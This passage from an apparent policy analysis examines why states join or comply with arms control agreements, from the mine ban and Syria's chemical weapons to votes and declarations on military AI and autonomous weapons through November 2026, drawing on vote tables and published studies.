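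Because states reciprocate, the same treaty can lead to restraint in one war and abuse in another. If both sides have ratified, each knows what the other considers a violation and can retaliate in kind. But once one side cheats, the other probably will too. The states most likely to fight are also slow to accept the rules. Wallace found in *Regulating Conflict* that states that had fought wars before were more reluctant to ratify the Geneva Conventions and their 1977 protocols, whether they had won or lost.

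Reciprocity is weaker in a ban on mines, which binds a member even if its enemy never joined, as Poland complained when it left.

In the same research, Lippert also scored 22 European agreements by how long they lasted and whether the parties went to war. Thirteen succeeded fully, four failed and five had mixed results. Great-power rivalry was present in 15 of the 22, but it did not by itself make them fail. Their outcomes depended on the type of limit. The table counts those 15 agreements using Lippert's scores.

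| Agreements between great-power rivals | Number | Full successes |
|---|---|---|
| With limits on each side's national forces | 8 | 2 |
| Without such limits | 7 | 6 |

The eight with national limits include the naval treaties between the world wars, the INF Treaty and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe. The two that succeeded fully were the settlements after the Second World War and the 1990 settlement for Germany. Most of the seven without national limits only kept forces out of a particular place, such as the Åland Islands in the Baltic. Demilitarizing an island requires little of a great power, so we would also expect this result if shallow agreements last longer.

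Lippert also found that agreements between great-power rivals tended to fail when they set national limits but had no outside body to carry them out. There are too few cases to tell which of these conditions mattered most. The agreements on Kosovo, Georgia and eastern Ukraine scored the same on every condition, yet the first two have held and the third collapsed. A treaty can also last for decades while its members secretly cheat, so its survival doesn't show that they complied.

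T. Camber Warren and colleagues returned to the IMF's Article VIII and found that a shift to the left or right in the governing party's position also affected whether a country kept its commitment. A forecast made when a state ratifies therefore becomes less reliable with each change of government.

### Destroyed mines and missed deadlines

The Mine Ban Treaty gives members four years to destroy their stocks and ten years to clear their mined land, with extensions available for clearance. Members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, which is good evidence that the treaty required substantial action from at least some of them. Finland destroyed about a million mines, finishing six months early in December 2015, but left the treaty ten years later. Its compliance had shown that it took its obligations seriously, but not that it would keep them if Russia became more dangerous.

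Four members missed the deadline for destroying their stocks: Belarus, Greece and Turkey in 2008, and Ukraine in 2010. Turkey finished in 2011. Belarus had inherited millions of Soviet mines that are dangerous to dismantle, and it finished in 2017 with help from the European Union. Chayes and Chayes had this kind of lapse in mind, and punishing it would have achieved little. Greece is much richer than Belarus but still had hundreds of thousands of mines 15 years after its deadline, so a lack of money is a poor excuse for its delay.

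Laying new mines is more serious than destroying old ones late, and it has been done mostly by members in armed conflict. Yemen admitted in 2013 that its forces had laid mines during an uprising in 2011. Human Rights Watch reported that Ukrainian forces scattered mines around the Russian-occupied city of Izium in 2022. In 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, another member, of laying new mines along their disputed border, which Cambodia denied. Danger seems to predict mine-laying much better than missed deadlines.

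### Syria after joining

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under the threat of American bombing, then declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, the last of which left the country in June 2014. By then Syria's air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Talmenes, according to investigators from the UN and the OPCW. Chlorine has so many ordinary uses that members may keep it, but the convention forbids using it as a weapon. In April 2017 government aircraft attacked Khan Shaykhun with sarin, which Syria had supposedly given up, and killed more than 80 people. A chlorine attack on Douma a year later killed 43.

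In 2014, Syria would have rated highly on compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention if judged by the tonnes of chemical weapons destroyed, but among the worst members in the convention's history if judged by use. Both ratings would be accurate. The convention probably reduced the amount of sarin the government could use, but it did not end the civil war, which was the reason for using gas.

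The threat that had made Syria join also weakened. Kaplow (2015) notes in *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations* that violators of security treaties often face sanctions or even attack, but that other states decide case by case whom to punish. The United States bombed Syrian targets in 2017 and again, with Britain and France, in 2018. Russia used its Security Council veto to end the investigation that had blamed Syria for Khan Shaykhun. The Syrian government had good reason to think it could survive the consequences of violating the treaty.

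### Do the facts that predict joining also predict compliance?

Most states that join keep their promises. A state with no stock of a weapon, no programme to build it and no enemy against whom it would be useful is likely to join and will find it easy to comply. Predictions that such a state will keep its promise will nearly always be right, but the treaty will have changed its behaviour very little.

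Outside pressure predicts whether a state will join an agreement better than it predicts whether the state will comply. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 while it had a secret nuclear weapons programme, and gave up the programme only after further American pressure. Libya also joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under pressure, but hid some of its mustard gas until a new government declared it in 2011. As in Syria, pressure got both states to join but did not ensure honest compliance, which depended on whether others kept monitoring and pressing them.

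The predictions also differ when circumstances change after a state has joined. Ukraine's exposure was much lower when it ratified the mine ban in 2005 than when Russia invaded in 2022. A model of compliance, like a model of exits, therefore needs a new measure of exposure for each year, as well as data on the conduct of the state's rivals.

Forecasters should therefore record why a state joined as well as whether it did. In the invented example, pressure brought the ambitious states into one treaty and lowered its members' compliance rate to 70 percent, but that treaty restrained 20 states. The treaty with 80 percent compliance did not restrain any.

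## Which states have joined or refused AI agreements so far?

Unlike researchers who study landmines, those who study AI have almost no ratifications to count, because governments have mostly agreed on declarations and UN resolutions that create no legal duty. The table lists the main agreements up to late November 2026. Results for votes on autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without further human action) are from the full General Assembly, except for 2026, when they are from the Assembly's disarmament committee.

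| Date | Agreement | What it asks | Binding? | States that joined | Important states that did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | REAIM, The Hague | Responsible military use of AI | No | More than 50 | India, Israel, Russia |
| Nov 2023 | US-led Political Declaration | Legal review, testing and oversight of military AI | No | Nearly 60 by late 2024 | China, India, Russia |
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Cooperation on the risks of the most advanced AI | No | 28 and the EU | Russia (not invited) |
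| Dec 2023 | UN vote, autonomous weapons | A report on states' views | No | 152 | India, Russia (voted no) |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement | Work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks | No | 27 and the EU | China |
| Sept 2024 | Council of Europe convention | Protection of human rights and democracy when AI is used | Yes, once in force | 9 and the EU on the first day | China, India, Russia (not eligible) |
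| Sept 2024 | REAIM, Seoul | More detailed principles for military AI | No | More than 60 | China, India, Russia |
| Dec 2024 | UN vote, autonomous weapons | Consultations open to all states | No | 166 | Russia, North Korea (voted no) |
| Feb 2025 | Paris summit statement | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI | No | About 60 | United States, Britain |
| Late 2025 | UN vote, autonomous weapons | Completion of the elements of an instrument | No | 164 | United States, Russia, Israel (voted no) |
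| Feb 2026 | REAIM, A Coruña | Twenty principles for military AI | No | 35, later 45 | United States, China, India, Russia |
| Feb 2026 | UN vote, scientific panel | Appointment of 40 experts to assess AI | No | 117 | United States (voted no) |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Secure and trustworthy AI, with voluntary projects | No | 86 | The United States and China both joined |
| Oct 2026 | UN committee vote, autonomous weapons | A move to negotiations | No | 163 | United States, Russia, Israel (voted no) |
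| Nov 2026 | Paris Call | Outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts about serious incidents | No | 6 | United States, China |
| Nov 2026 | Review conference on conventional weapons | Drafting of an instrument by 2028 | Undecided | 128, by consensus | None |

A state may be absent from an AI agreement because it was not invited, rather than because it refused. Britain chose the guests for its summit at Bletchley Park and left out Russia, whereas all 193 UN members may vote in the General Assembly. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) reports that only a few states take part continuously in the main AI initiatives and that many parts of the world are hardly represented. A model of who joins therefore has to start from the list of states that could have joined, which differs for almost every row of the table.

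### The military declarations

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits on the responsible use of AI by armed forces. Support rose from more than 50 states in The Hague to more than 60 in Seoul, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 governments attending endorsed the text on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

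Some governments endorsed the declaration only after the summit closed. RSIS counted 40 endorsements three weeks later, and the official list in *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) has 45. A forecaster who counted endorsements on the closing day would have recorded ten eventual supporters as refusing. Studies of endorsement, like those of ratification, need to record such states as "not yet".

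The A Coruña text affirms human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourages clear chains of command, testing and training. Governments also agreed to share information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security". Some were still uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, said Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process. Delegates said tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments hesitant to sign joint agreements. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the choice a "prisoner's dilemma", since governments want responsible limits but don't want to limit themselves while their adversaries press ahead.

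The fall may also have happened because governments had moved the discussion to the UN, where a parallel process on military AI began in 2024. RSIS rejects this explanation because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the UN resolutions themselves to bring the summits' ideas to more states.

An expert commission set up through REAIM had recommended a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the governments left this out of the A Coruña text. RSIS is not surprised, because every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a 2025 General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. Britain, France and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons, endorsed the A Coruña text but might not have done so if it had covered their arsenals.

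The first version of the US declaration, presented in February 2023, included a sentence on human control over nuclear weapons. The final version, which other states began to endorse in November, omitted it.

A government that doesn't endorse a declaration may still support limits. Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand are not on Spain's list of states that endorsed the A Coruña declaration, yet in October 2026 all three proposed negotiations on a legally binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The other states behind the proposal, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama, did endorse the declaration. The list also includes Ukraine, South Korea and Finland, but not Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania or Poland.

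### A vote and an endorsement on the same subject

The Netherlands and South Korea put a resolution on military AI to the General Assembly's disarmament committee in November 2025. It passed by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record of the session by the campaign group Reaching Critical Will. Three months later, the same two governments' summit process received 35 endorsements.

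The two figures are not strictly comparable, because fewer than half of the UN's members attended the summit. Still, most of the 85 that did declined to endorse the text on the day, while over 90 percent of the states that voted in New York had supported the resolution. The resolution also required very little of states. Its main new element was three days of informal discussion in Geneva, and the Dutch delegate promised a "gradual step by step approach" with no fixed end point.

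Some governments objected even to that. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript of the session, records their reasons. Russia voted no because it thought the resolution promoted an "exclusively Western approach" built on the idea of responsible use. Its delegate also called it unacceptable to exaggerate the risks of AI, which Russia believes can make weapons more effective and reduce mistakes.

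Iran abstained, arguing that it was too early to say that existing international law fully applies to AI. It also argued that a few countries must not monopolize the technology. It voted against the paragraphs that mentioned responsible use, which it considered a vague and selective idea. Belarus also abstained, complaining that the resolution lacked clear definitions and that other UN bodies were already discussing the subject.

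These are public explanations, and governments may also have private ones. Still, Russia and Iran both objected partly to who had written the rules, so they might accept similar limits from a different sponsor.

### Four votes on autonomous weapons

The General Assembly has considered a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Each resolution goes first to the disarmament committee, where every UN member has a seat, and then to the full Assembly.

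| Year | Committee (yes, no, abstain) | Full Assembly (yes, no, abstain) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |

Between 2023 and 2025, support fell in the committee but rose in the full Assembly. Attendance probably explains most of this difference. The Assembly's 2023 vote took place three days before Christmas, and ten fewer states took part than in the committee. In 2024, yes votes rose from 161 in the committee to 166 in the Assembly because Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada added theirs, as *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* explains. These five states had most likely missed the committee vote, since seven more states voted in the Assembly.

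The committee voted again on 29 October 2026, with 163 in favour, 5 against and 9 abstaining (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Support in the committee has stayed between 91 and 93 percent of the votes cast in all four years.

This stability is impressive because the sponsors have gradually asked for more. The 2023 resolution requested a report, and the 2024 one created a new forum for discussion at the UN (Human Rights Watch, 2024). In 2025 governments called for work on the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation", a phrase that Stop Killer Robots found disappointingly modest in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The 2026 resolution called on states to "advance to negotiations". Yet none of the four resolutions required any state to give up a weapon, so support for them is poor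 evidence of which states would accept a ban.

The list of opponents has changed more than the total. Russia and Belarus have voted no every time. India voted no in 2023 and abstained in 2024. Israel abstained in 2023, and the United States voted yes in 2023 and 2024, but both voted no in 2026, when the only other opponents were Russia, Belarus and North Korea.

### How the review conference dropped the word "negotiate"

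The resolutions were all addressed, at least in part, to the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW works by consensus, which had earlier led governments to negotiate the bans on landmines and cluster munitions outside it. In November 2023 the members told a group of experts to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", as Human Rights Watch reported. The experts finished in September 2026 by agreeing on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The members then met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the text.

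The seven states that wanted a binding treaty proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027, while Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chosen to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

A clear majority backed Schialer's version early in the week, and a dozen states supported the faster one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that by Thursday evening, objections had left every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. On Friday the majority began to make concessions. A "protocol", which would have been binding, became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".

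Under the draft at about 2 a.m. on Saturday, states would negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions" and settle its legal status later. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed the mention of prohibitions.

The 128 members agreed that the experts would "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028. The members will decide whether it should be binding only after that, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). For the previous three years, the experts' task had covered only the elements of an instrument. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the agreement a "significant achievement"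 but admitted that others would see it less positively.

Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and part of the account of the closed sessions is based on what delegates said in the corridors. The central point doesn't depend on those remarks, because Jurist also reports that Russia and the United States prevented a mandate for a treaty. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters story, reports that Israel was also opposed.

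The United States said it preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. It has also said that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Neither government claimed that the weapons should be free of all rules.

A consensus decision is nearly useless for forecasting because it doesn't distinguish Austria's position from Russia's. Public statements are more informative. Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that campaigns for a ban, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. That is about three-fifths as many as the 163 that had voted three weeks earlier for negotiations on an instrument of unspecified status. The coalition has an interest in a high number, and "open to negotiating" is a loose category, so probably fewer than 98 states are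 ready to ratify a treaty.

Some of the states pressing for a treaty have stayed out of earlier weapons treaties. Pakistan, which has joined neither the mine ban nor the cluster munitions ban, told the conference that its credibility depended on this decision. Egypt, which is outside both bans and the Chemical Weapons Convention, wanted a time limit on the negotiations.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

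Governments have also held a series of summits on civilian AI. At the first, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union issued a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable systems. The United States, China and India all joined. In Seoul the following May, 27 countries and the EU promised in a ministerial statement to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. China attended but did not endorse the statement.

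At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". The British government complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little on national security. A yes-or-no variable would record both refusals as zero, despite the different reasons for them.

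The declaration from the New Delhi summit of February 2026 drew the most support. Two international organizations and 86 countries, including the United States and China, backed it, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). It contains no concrete commitments. On security, the governments agreed only that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

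Support may have tripled partly because the promises became weaker, but the hosts also invited many more countries. Bletchley was a small meeting about the most dangerous AI systems, while New Delhi was a huge event about AI in general and the first in the series held in a developing country.

Fewer states have joined the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety and security that President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November 2026. The Next Web reported that month that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies had signed it. The United States and China had not. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so weak wording evidently doesn't guarantee many signatories. But the declaration was less than four weeks old at the start of December, and more governments may still sign.

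### The only treaty

The Council of Europe's convention on AI is the only treaty in the table. It requires its parties to make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and nine states signed that day along with the EU: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, Britain and the United States. Canada, Japan and Switzerland were among those that signed in 2025.

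The convention enters into force about three months after it receives five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. No government ratified it in the first year. That is slow but not extraordinary, since the average environmental treaty also received very few ratifications in its first year.

Only the Council of Europe's members, the EU and the eleven outside states that helped negotiate the Council's AI convention may sign it before it enters into force, which excludes China, India and all of Africa. Five of those eleven states were Latin American and none was African (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the Council's AI committee only in 2025, after the negotiations had ended.

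The treaty also excludes national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Israel and the United States could therefore sign it in 2024 without accepting any limit on military AI, so their signatures are weak evidence of how they would treat an agreement that contained one.

### Governments that changed their answer

The next table follows four governments through the seven declarations from the REAIM and civilian summits.

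| Declaration | United States | China | Britain | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, military (Feb 2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bletchley, civilian (Nov 2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, civilian (May 2024) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, military (Sept 2024) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Paris, civilian (Feb 2025) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A Coruña, military (Feb 2026) | No | No | Yes | No |
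| New Delhi, civilian (Feb 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each of the four states has joined some agreements and refused others, and no two have the same record. India is the most consistent, since it endorsed every civilian agreement and no military one. China supported the first declaration of each kind and has since joined only civilian ones. Britain has refused only one agreement.

The United States joined the first four and then declined the next two, after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Its decisions in February 2026 are the hardest for any model to reproduce. On 5 February it did not join the A Coruña text. A week later the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the members of a scientific panel on AI, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's role.

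On 20 February Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, told the New Delhi summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI". The next day the United States endorsed the summit's declaration. Its enemies, alliances and weapons were the same as two weeks earlier, and only the text it was considering was different.

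## Does security exposure explain who signed the AI agreements?

A change in security threats doesn't explain why a government would refuse one AI declaration and endorse another two weeks later. Threats could still explain why some governments are more reluctant than others to accept the same text. So far, they seem to matter little for declarations that forbid nothing and somewhat more for votes that could lead to a ban.

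### Support for a ban on autonomous weapons

In *Predictors of support for a ban on killer robots* (2021), the political scientist Ondřej Rosendorf examined why about 30 states wanted to ban autonomous weapons in advance. Rosendorf hypothesised that states favour such preventive bans when they lack the means or motive to develop the weapon. A state that could never build the weapon gives up almost nothing by banning it, and gains if richer states don't build it either.

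Rosendorf tested this on a dataset of national positions at a single point in time. States with more money and technology were less likely to support a ban, while states with a strong humanitarian record or long involvement in certain arms control bodies were more likely to. The reported results concern capacity, political system and humanitarian record, and include no effect of rivals or threats. The study is therefore better evidence about how a state's stake in the capability affects its position than about how danger does.

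Democracies and autocracies were both less likely to support a ban than regimes in between. This is surprising for democracies, which Karlas expects to join treaties on inhumane weapons more readily. Perhaps democracies want machines that spare their soldiers and autocracies want machines that can't mutiny, but that is a guess. The result for arms control bodies is also hard to interpret, because a state with a long record in them may simply have felt safe for a long time. Nuclear-free zones posed the same problem for Mathy's study.

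In a passage from the conclusion that appears on Altmetric, which tracks online mentions of research, Rosendorf warned campaigners that insisting on prohibition would make it "exceedingly difficult" to bring in the most relevant countries, including Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The warning has held up fairly well. Of these four, all but South Korea were among the five states that voted against moving to negotiations in October 2026.

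The study predates the General Assembly's votes on autonomous weapons, which began in 2023, and the choice facing governments has changed since then. The Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare* (2025) sorts states into traditionalists, who would rely on existing law, prohibitionists, who want a ban, and dualists, who want a treaty that bans some uses and regulates others. Several rich states have moved toward legal limits. *The Political Landscape*, a survey of national positions, reports that Belgium co-sponsored an Austrian resolution calling for a binding instrument by 2026, and that Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejected weapons that operate entirely without human control. A model of support for a total ban doesn't capture the dualist position.

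There seems to be no newer statistical study of the votes, apart from a student project that forecasts national positions on autonomous weapons. There also seems to be no statistical study of the REAIM endorsements, but the lists of endorsers are public and allow a rough test.

### Who dropped out between 2023 and 2026

The Government of the Netherlands (2023) listed 57 supporters of the first REAIM text, and Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists 45 for the third. Thirty-three states are on both lists, 24 are only on the first, and 12 are only on the third. The table groups these states by region and alliance, using NATO's current membership.

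| Group | Endorsed in 2023 | Endorsed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NATO members that border Russia (6) | 6 | 2 |
| Other European NATO members (24) | 21 | 21 |
| Arab League | 8 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 | 3 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2 | 3 |
| All others | 17 | 15 |
| Total | 57 | 45 |

Some of the newcomers are in serious danger. Ukraine is at war, and Pakistan fears India. Ukraine did not attend the summit that produced the first list, as TechSpot reported at the time, so its absence from that list was not a refusal. South Korea and Finland, which also have dangerous neighbours, endorsed both texts.

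The middle summit is harder to use. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) lists 61 supporters in total but doesn't name them. The Readable's *Full statement* (2024) names the United States, Britain, Japan and Australia, and TRT World's *AI use in military gets endorsement from US, 59 others in Seoul* adds Ukraine. None of these reports shows when the Baltic states or Poland left.

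Security threats seem to have deterred states less from endorsing the 2026 REAIM text than from joining the Mine Ban Treaty. Of the ten states in the five pairs of rivals discussed with the Chemical Weapons Convention, only Iraq belonged to the Mine Ban Treaty in late 2025, compared with 88 percent of all other states. Three of the ten (Armenia, Pakistan and South Korea) endorsed the REAIM text, even though their rivals did not. That is 30 percent, compared with 23 percent of the UN's other members. Ten hand-picked states are not enough for a precise estimate, but an effect as large as the one for mines would probably have shown up.

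The terms of REAIM (2026) may explain why there was no such effect. The text only "invites" governments and companies to follow its principles. Measures to build confidence between states are voluntary, and visits to facilities should take place only "where feasible and consistent with national security". REAIM (2026) mentions that AI may advance faster than the methods for checking it, perhaps as far as artificial superintelligence, but prohibits no capability. The cost of restraint, C, in the rule for one state's decision is therefore close to zero, and a threat can't turn the result negative by itself.

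### Russia's neighbours

The refusals of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland don't fit this so easily. All four endorsed the 2023 text but are missing from the 2026 list, and by the time of the summit all four had left the mine ban or were leaving it. Among NATO's European members, two of the six that border Russia endorsed in 2026, compared with 21 of the other 24. The three in that larger group that didn't endorse are Montenegro, North Macedonia and Slovakia.

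If the seven absences had fallen at random among the 30 European members, the chance that they would include at least four of the six states bordering Russia would be about 1.6 percent. That would be good evidence that threat matters if each state had decided alone, but the four absent border states had coordinated their exits from the mine ban. Counting those four as a single decision leaves 27 decisions and four refusals. The chance that at least one refusal would then come from a state or group on the Russian border is 39 percent, so the pattern is not evidence that threat matters.

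Other dividing lines are also easy to find once the list is known. Half of NATO's 14 formerly communist members are missing from it, while all 16 of the other European members are on it. If the seven absences had fallen at random among these 30 countries, the chance of a split that clean would be about 0.2 percent. A communist past therefore separates the endorsers from the rest better than a border with Russia does, and it would explain why Finland and Norway endorsed and Estonia did not. A history of Soviet domination may well make a government more afraid of Russia today, but nobody would have chosen it as the measure of threat before seeing the list.

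An earlier vote on a different text provides better evidence. In December 2024 the same four states abstained when the General Assembly voted on autonomous weapons. So did Romania, Türkiye and Ukraine, according to Human Rights Watch, along with eight states outside Europe: China, India, Iran, Israel, Syria, Saudi Arabia, Nicaragua and Fiji. The European abstainers are all close to Russia. The first four border it on land, Romania and Türkiye lie across the Black Sea from it, and Ukraine was fighting it. Most of the other abstainers also had a serious rival, but Fiji had no obvious one.

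Not every state in danger abstains. In the vote recorded in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), Finland, Norway, South Korea and Pakistan neither abstained nor joined the three states that voted against. Nine members, including Azerbaijan, did not vote.

Ukraine, Romania and Türkiye abstained in 2024 but endorsed the REAIM text in 2026. Ukraine had also endorsed the second REAIM text three months before it abstained. It was already using AI-enabled drones against Russia and could accept principles for using them responsibly, but a process that might end in a ban was a greater risk. Seven heavily armed or threatened states make the same distinction by belonging to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons but refusing the bans on mines and cluster munitions.

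Risse found that, on average across more than a thousand General Assembly resolutions, ordinary rivalries barely affect votes. Many of those resolutions were about weapons or regions that don't concern the states voting. The abstentions don't contradict this result, but they suggest that threats can affect a vote when the resolution concerns a weapon that a frightened government expects to need soon.

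### Washington, military AI and the neighbours

The Baltic states and Poland may have declined a text that placed no burden on them because they did not want to annoy the United States, which had stayed out. Reuters reported that delegates at the summit blamed transatlantic tension for some governments' hesitation. A state that fears invasion needs its protector more than a safe state does. If this is right, the threat would affect its decision by making it more dependent on its ally, and the text's demands would hardly matter.

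Most allies did not behave this way. The United States has 31 allies in NATO and also protects Australia, Japan and South Korea. Of these 34 states, 27 (79 percent) endorsed the text that Washington refused. Of the other 158 UN members, excluding the United States, 18 (11 percent) did. Many of those 158 did not attend the summit, which exaggerates the gap, but American allies still made up most of the UN members that endorsed the text. They were also prominent among the supporters of the declaration that Washington led in November 2023. Wang of the *South China Morning Post* counted 45 states behind that declaration and noted how many were American partners.

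The 2024 vote counts against the explanation too. The United States voted yes, and the Baltic states and Poland abstained, so they were not following Washington then. Their doubts about limits on autonomy predate the Trump administration's return to office. They may have declined the REAIM text in 2026 because they expected nonbinding principles to become binding limits, or because American disapproval gave them one more reason to stay out. Their absence from the list is consistent with either reason, and it doesn't prove that they refused, since ten states added their names after the closing day.

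Having a stake in military AI predicts endorsement poorly. The United States, China, Russia, India and Israel did not endorse the declaration in 2026. Britain, France, South Korea, Türkiye and Ukraine did, though all five make or use advanced military technology. So Rosendorf's finding that capable states are less likely to support a ban doesn't apply to a declaration that lets them keep their existing systems. Human Rights Watch points out that many of the states that abstained or voted no in the autonomous weapons vote have been investing heavily in military AI. But governments usually invest in weapons because they feel threatened, so it is hard to separate the effect of their stake in military AI from the effect of the threats they face.

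Region explains who endorsed much better than security exposure does. Of the European Union's 27 members, 22 endorsed in 2026, and the five that did not form a continuous strip from Estonia to Slovakia. Among Arab League members, support fell in three years from eight states to one, Morocco. Iraq and Yemen have many security problems, but Qatar and Kuwait also dropped out, and it is unlikely that all seven states became more endangered over that period in a way that made a voluntary text less acceptable. Imitation, the host's invitations, or reasons that neighbours happen to share could explain both patterns, and two lists three years apart aren't enough to separate these explanations.

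The size of a state's diplomatic service probably matters outside Europe, where few governments have officials to spare for a series of summits on military AI. It explains little within Europe, where Iceland and Malta endorsed but Poland, which has far more diplomats than either, did not.

The lists can rule out a very strong effect of threats on whether states endorse this kind of text, but they can't measure a moderate one, because there are only 45 endorsements, most of the absent states published no reasons, and states in the same bloc often decide together. The lists are also consistent with threats having opposite effects in different states, as Glaser's argument would allow.

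### How AI differs from mines and nuclear weapons

The studies of older treaties measured how threats affect whether states join agreements that require them to give up a weapon. Most AI agreements so far haven't required states to give up anything, so threats should have less effect on who signs, as the comparison of the ten rivals suggests. A forecaster who applied Bae's estimate for hostile borders or Verdier's for rivalry to the next REAIM declaration would predict far too many refusals among threatened states.

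If governments do try to restrict military AI, the technology itself should strengthen the effect of security exposure. Nearly every weapon has a civilian counterpart, and in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that two features of a technology determine how much this hinders arms control. The first is how easily an outsider can tell its military and civilian versions apart, which determines how closely rivals must watch each other. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use it, which determines how many unrelated secrets an inspector might learn.

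| | Military use is easy to recognise | Military use is hard to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| The technology has few uses | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles to checking an agreement | Nuclear technology: states need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them |
| The technology has many uses | Warships and aircraft: states rely on spies and satellites, or limit what inspectors see | Cyber weapons, drones and space systems: the "dead zone" |

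Nuclear plants show how the second feature can save an agreement. The same equipment can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, so spies and satellites are not enough to tell which a plant is making. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage. But they did not object that inspections would endanger their other forces, because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about tanks or aircraft. West Germany eventually accepted inspection.

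A spacecraft that can approach and repair a satellite can also damage one. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that this made a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons impossible to verify, and that disclosing information through inspections could create "an unacceptable risk". Talks with the Soviet Union on these weapons failed. The two governments agreed on detailed inspections of missiles in 1987 and 1991, so their hostility alone can't explain the failure.

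Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies and found that agreements failed for almost all of those in the dead zone. They expect military AI to belong there. The difference between a military and a civilian system may lie deep in its code, and the same methods may be used in logistics, intelligence, weapons and commercial products. A government that let a rival examine one system could therefore reveal weaknesses in many others.

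This lowers p, the chance that the rival joins and complies, in the rule for one state's decision, or raises C if the state accepts inspectors. Either change makes a threatened state more likely to refuse, as Coe and Vaynman's earlier model also implies.

Vaynman and Volpe's argument calls for caution because they sorted the technologies by judgement and knew which agreements had failed, which may have influenced the sorting. They placed AI by predicting how armies will use it. Their argument also concerns states that need to verify a rival's conduct. A safe state that joins for humanitarian reasons doesn't need to do this, and the mine ban gained more than 160 members without a standing inspectorate. Difficult verification should therefore widen the gap in membership between threatened and safe states rather than keep everyone out.

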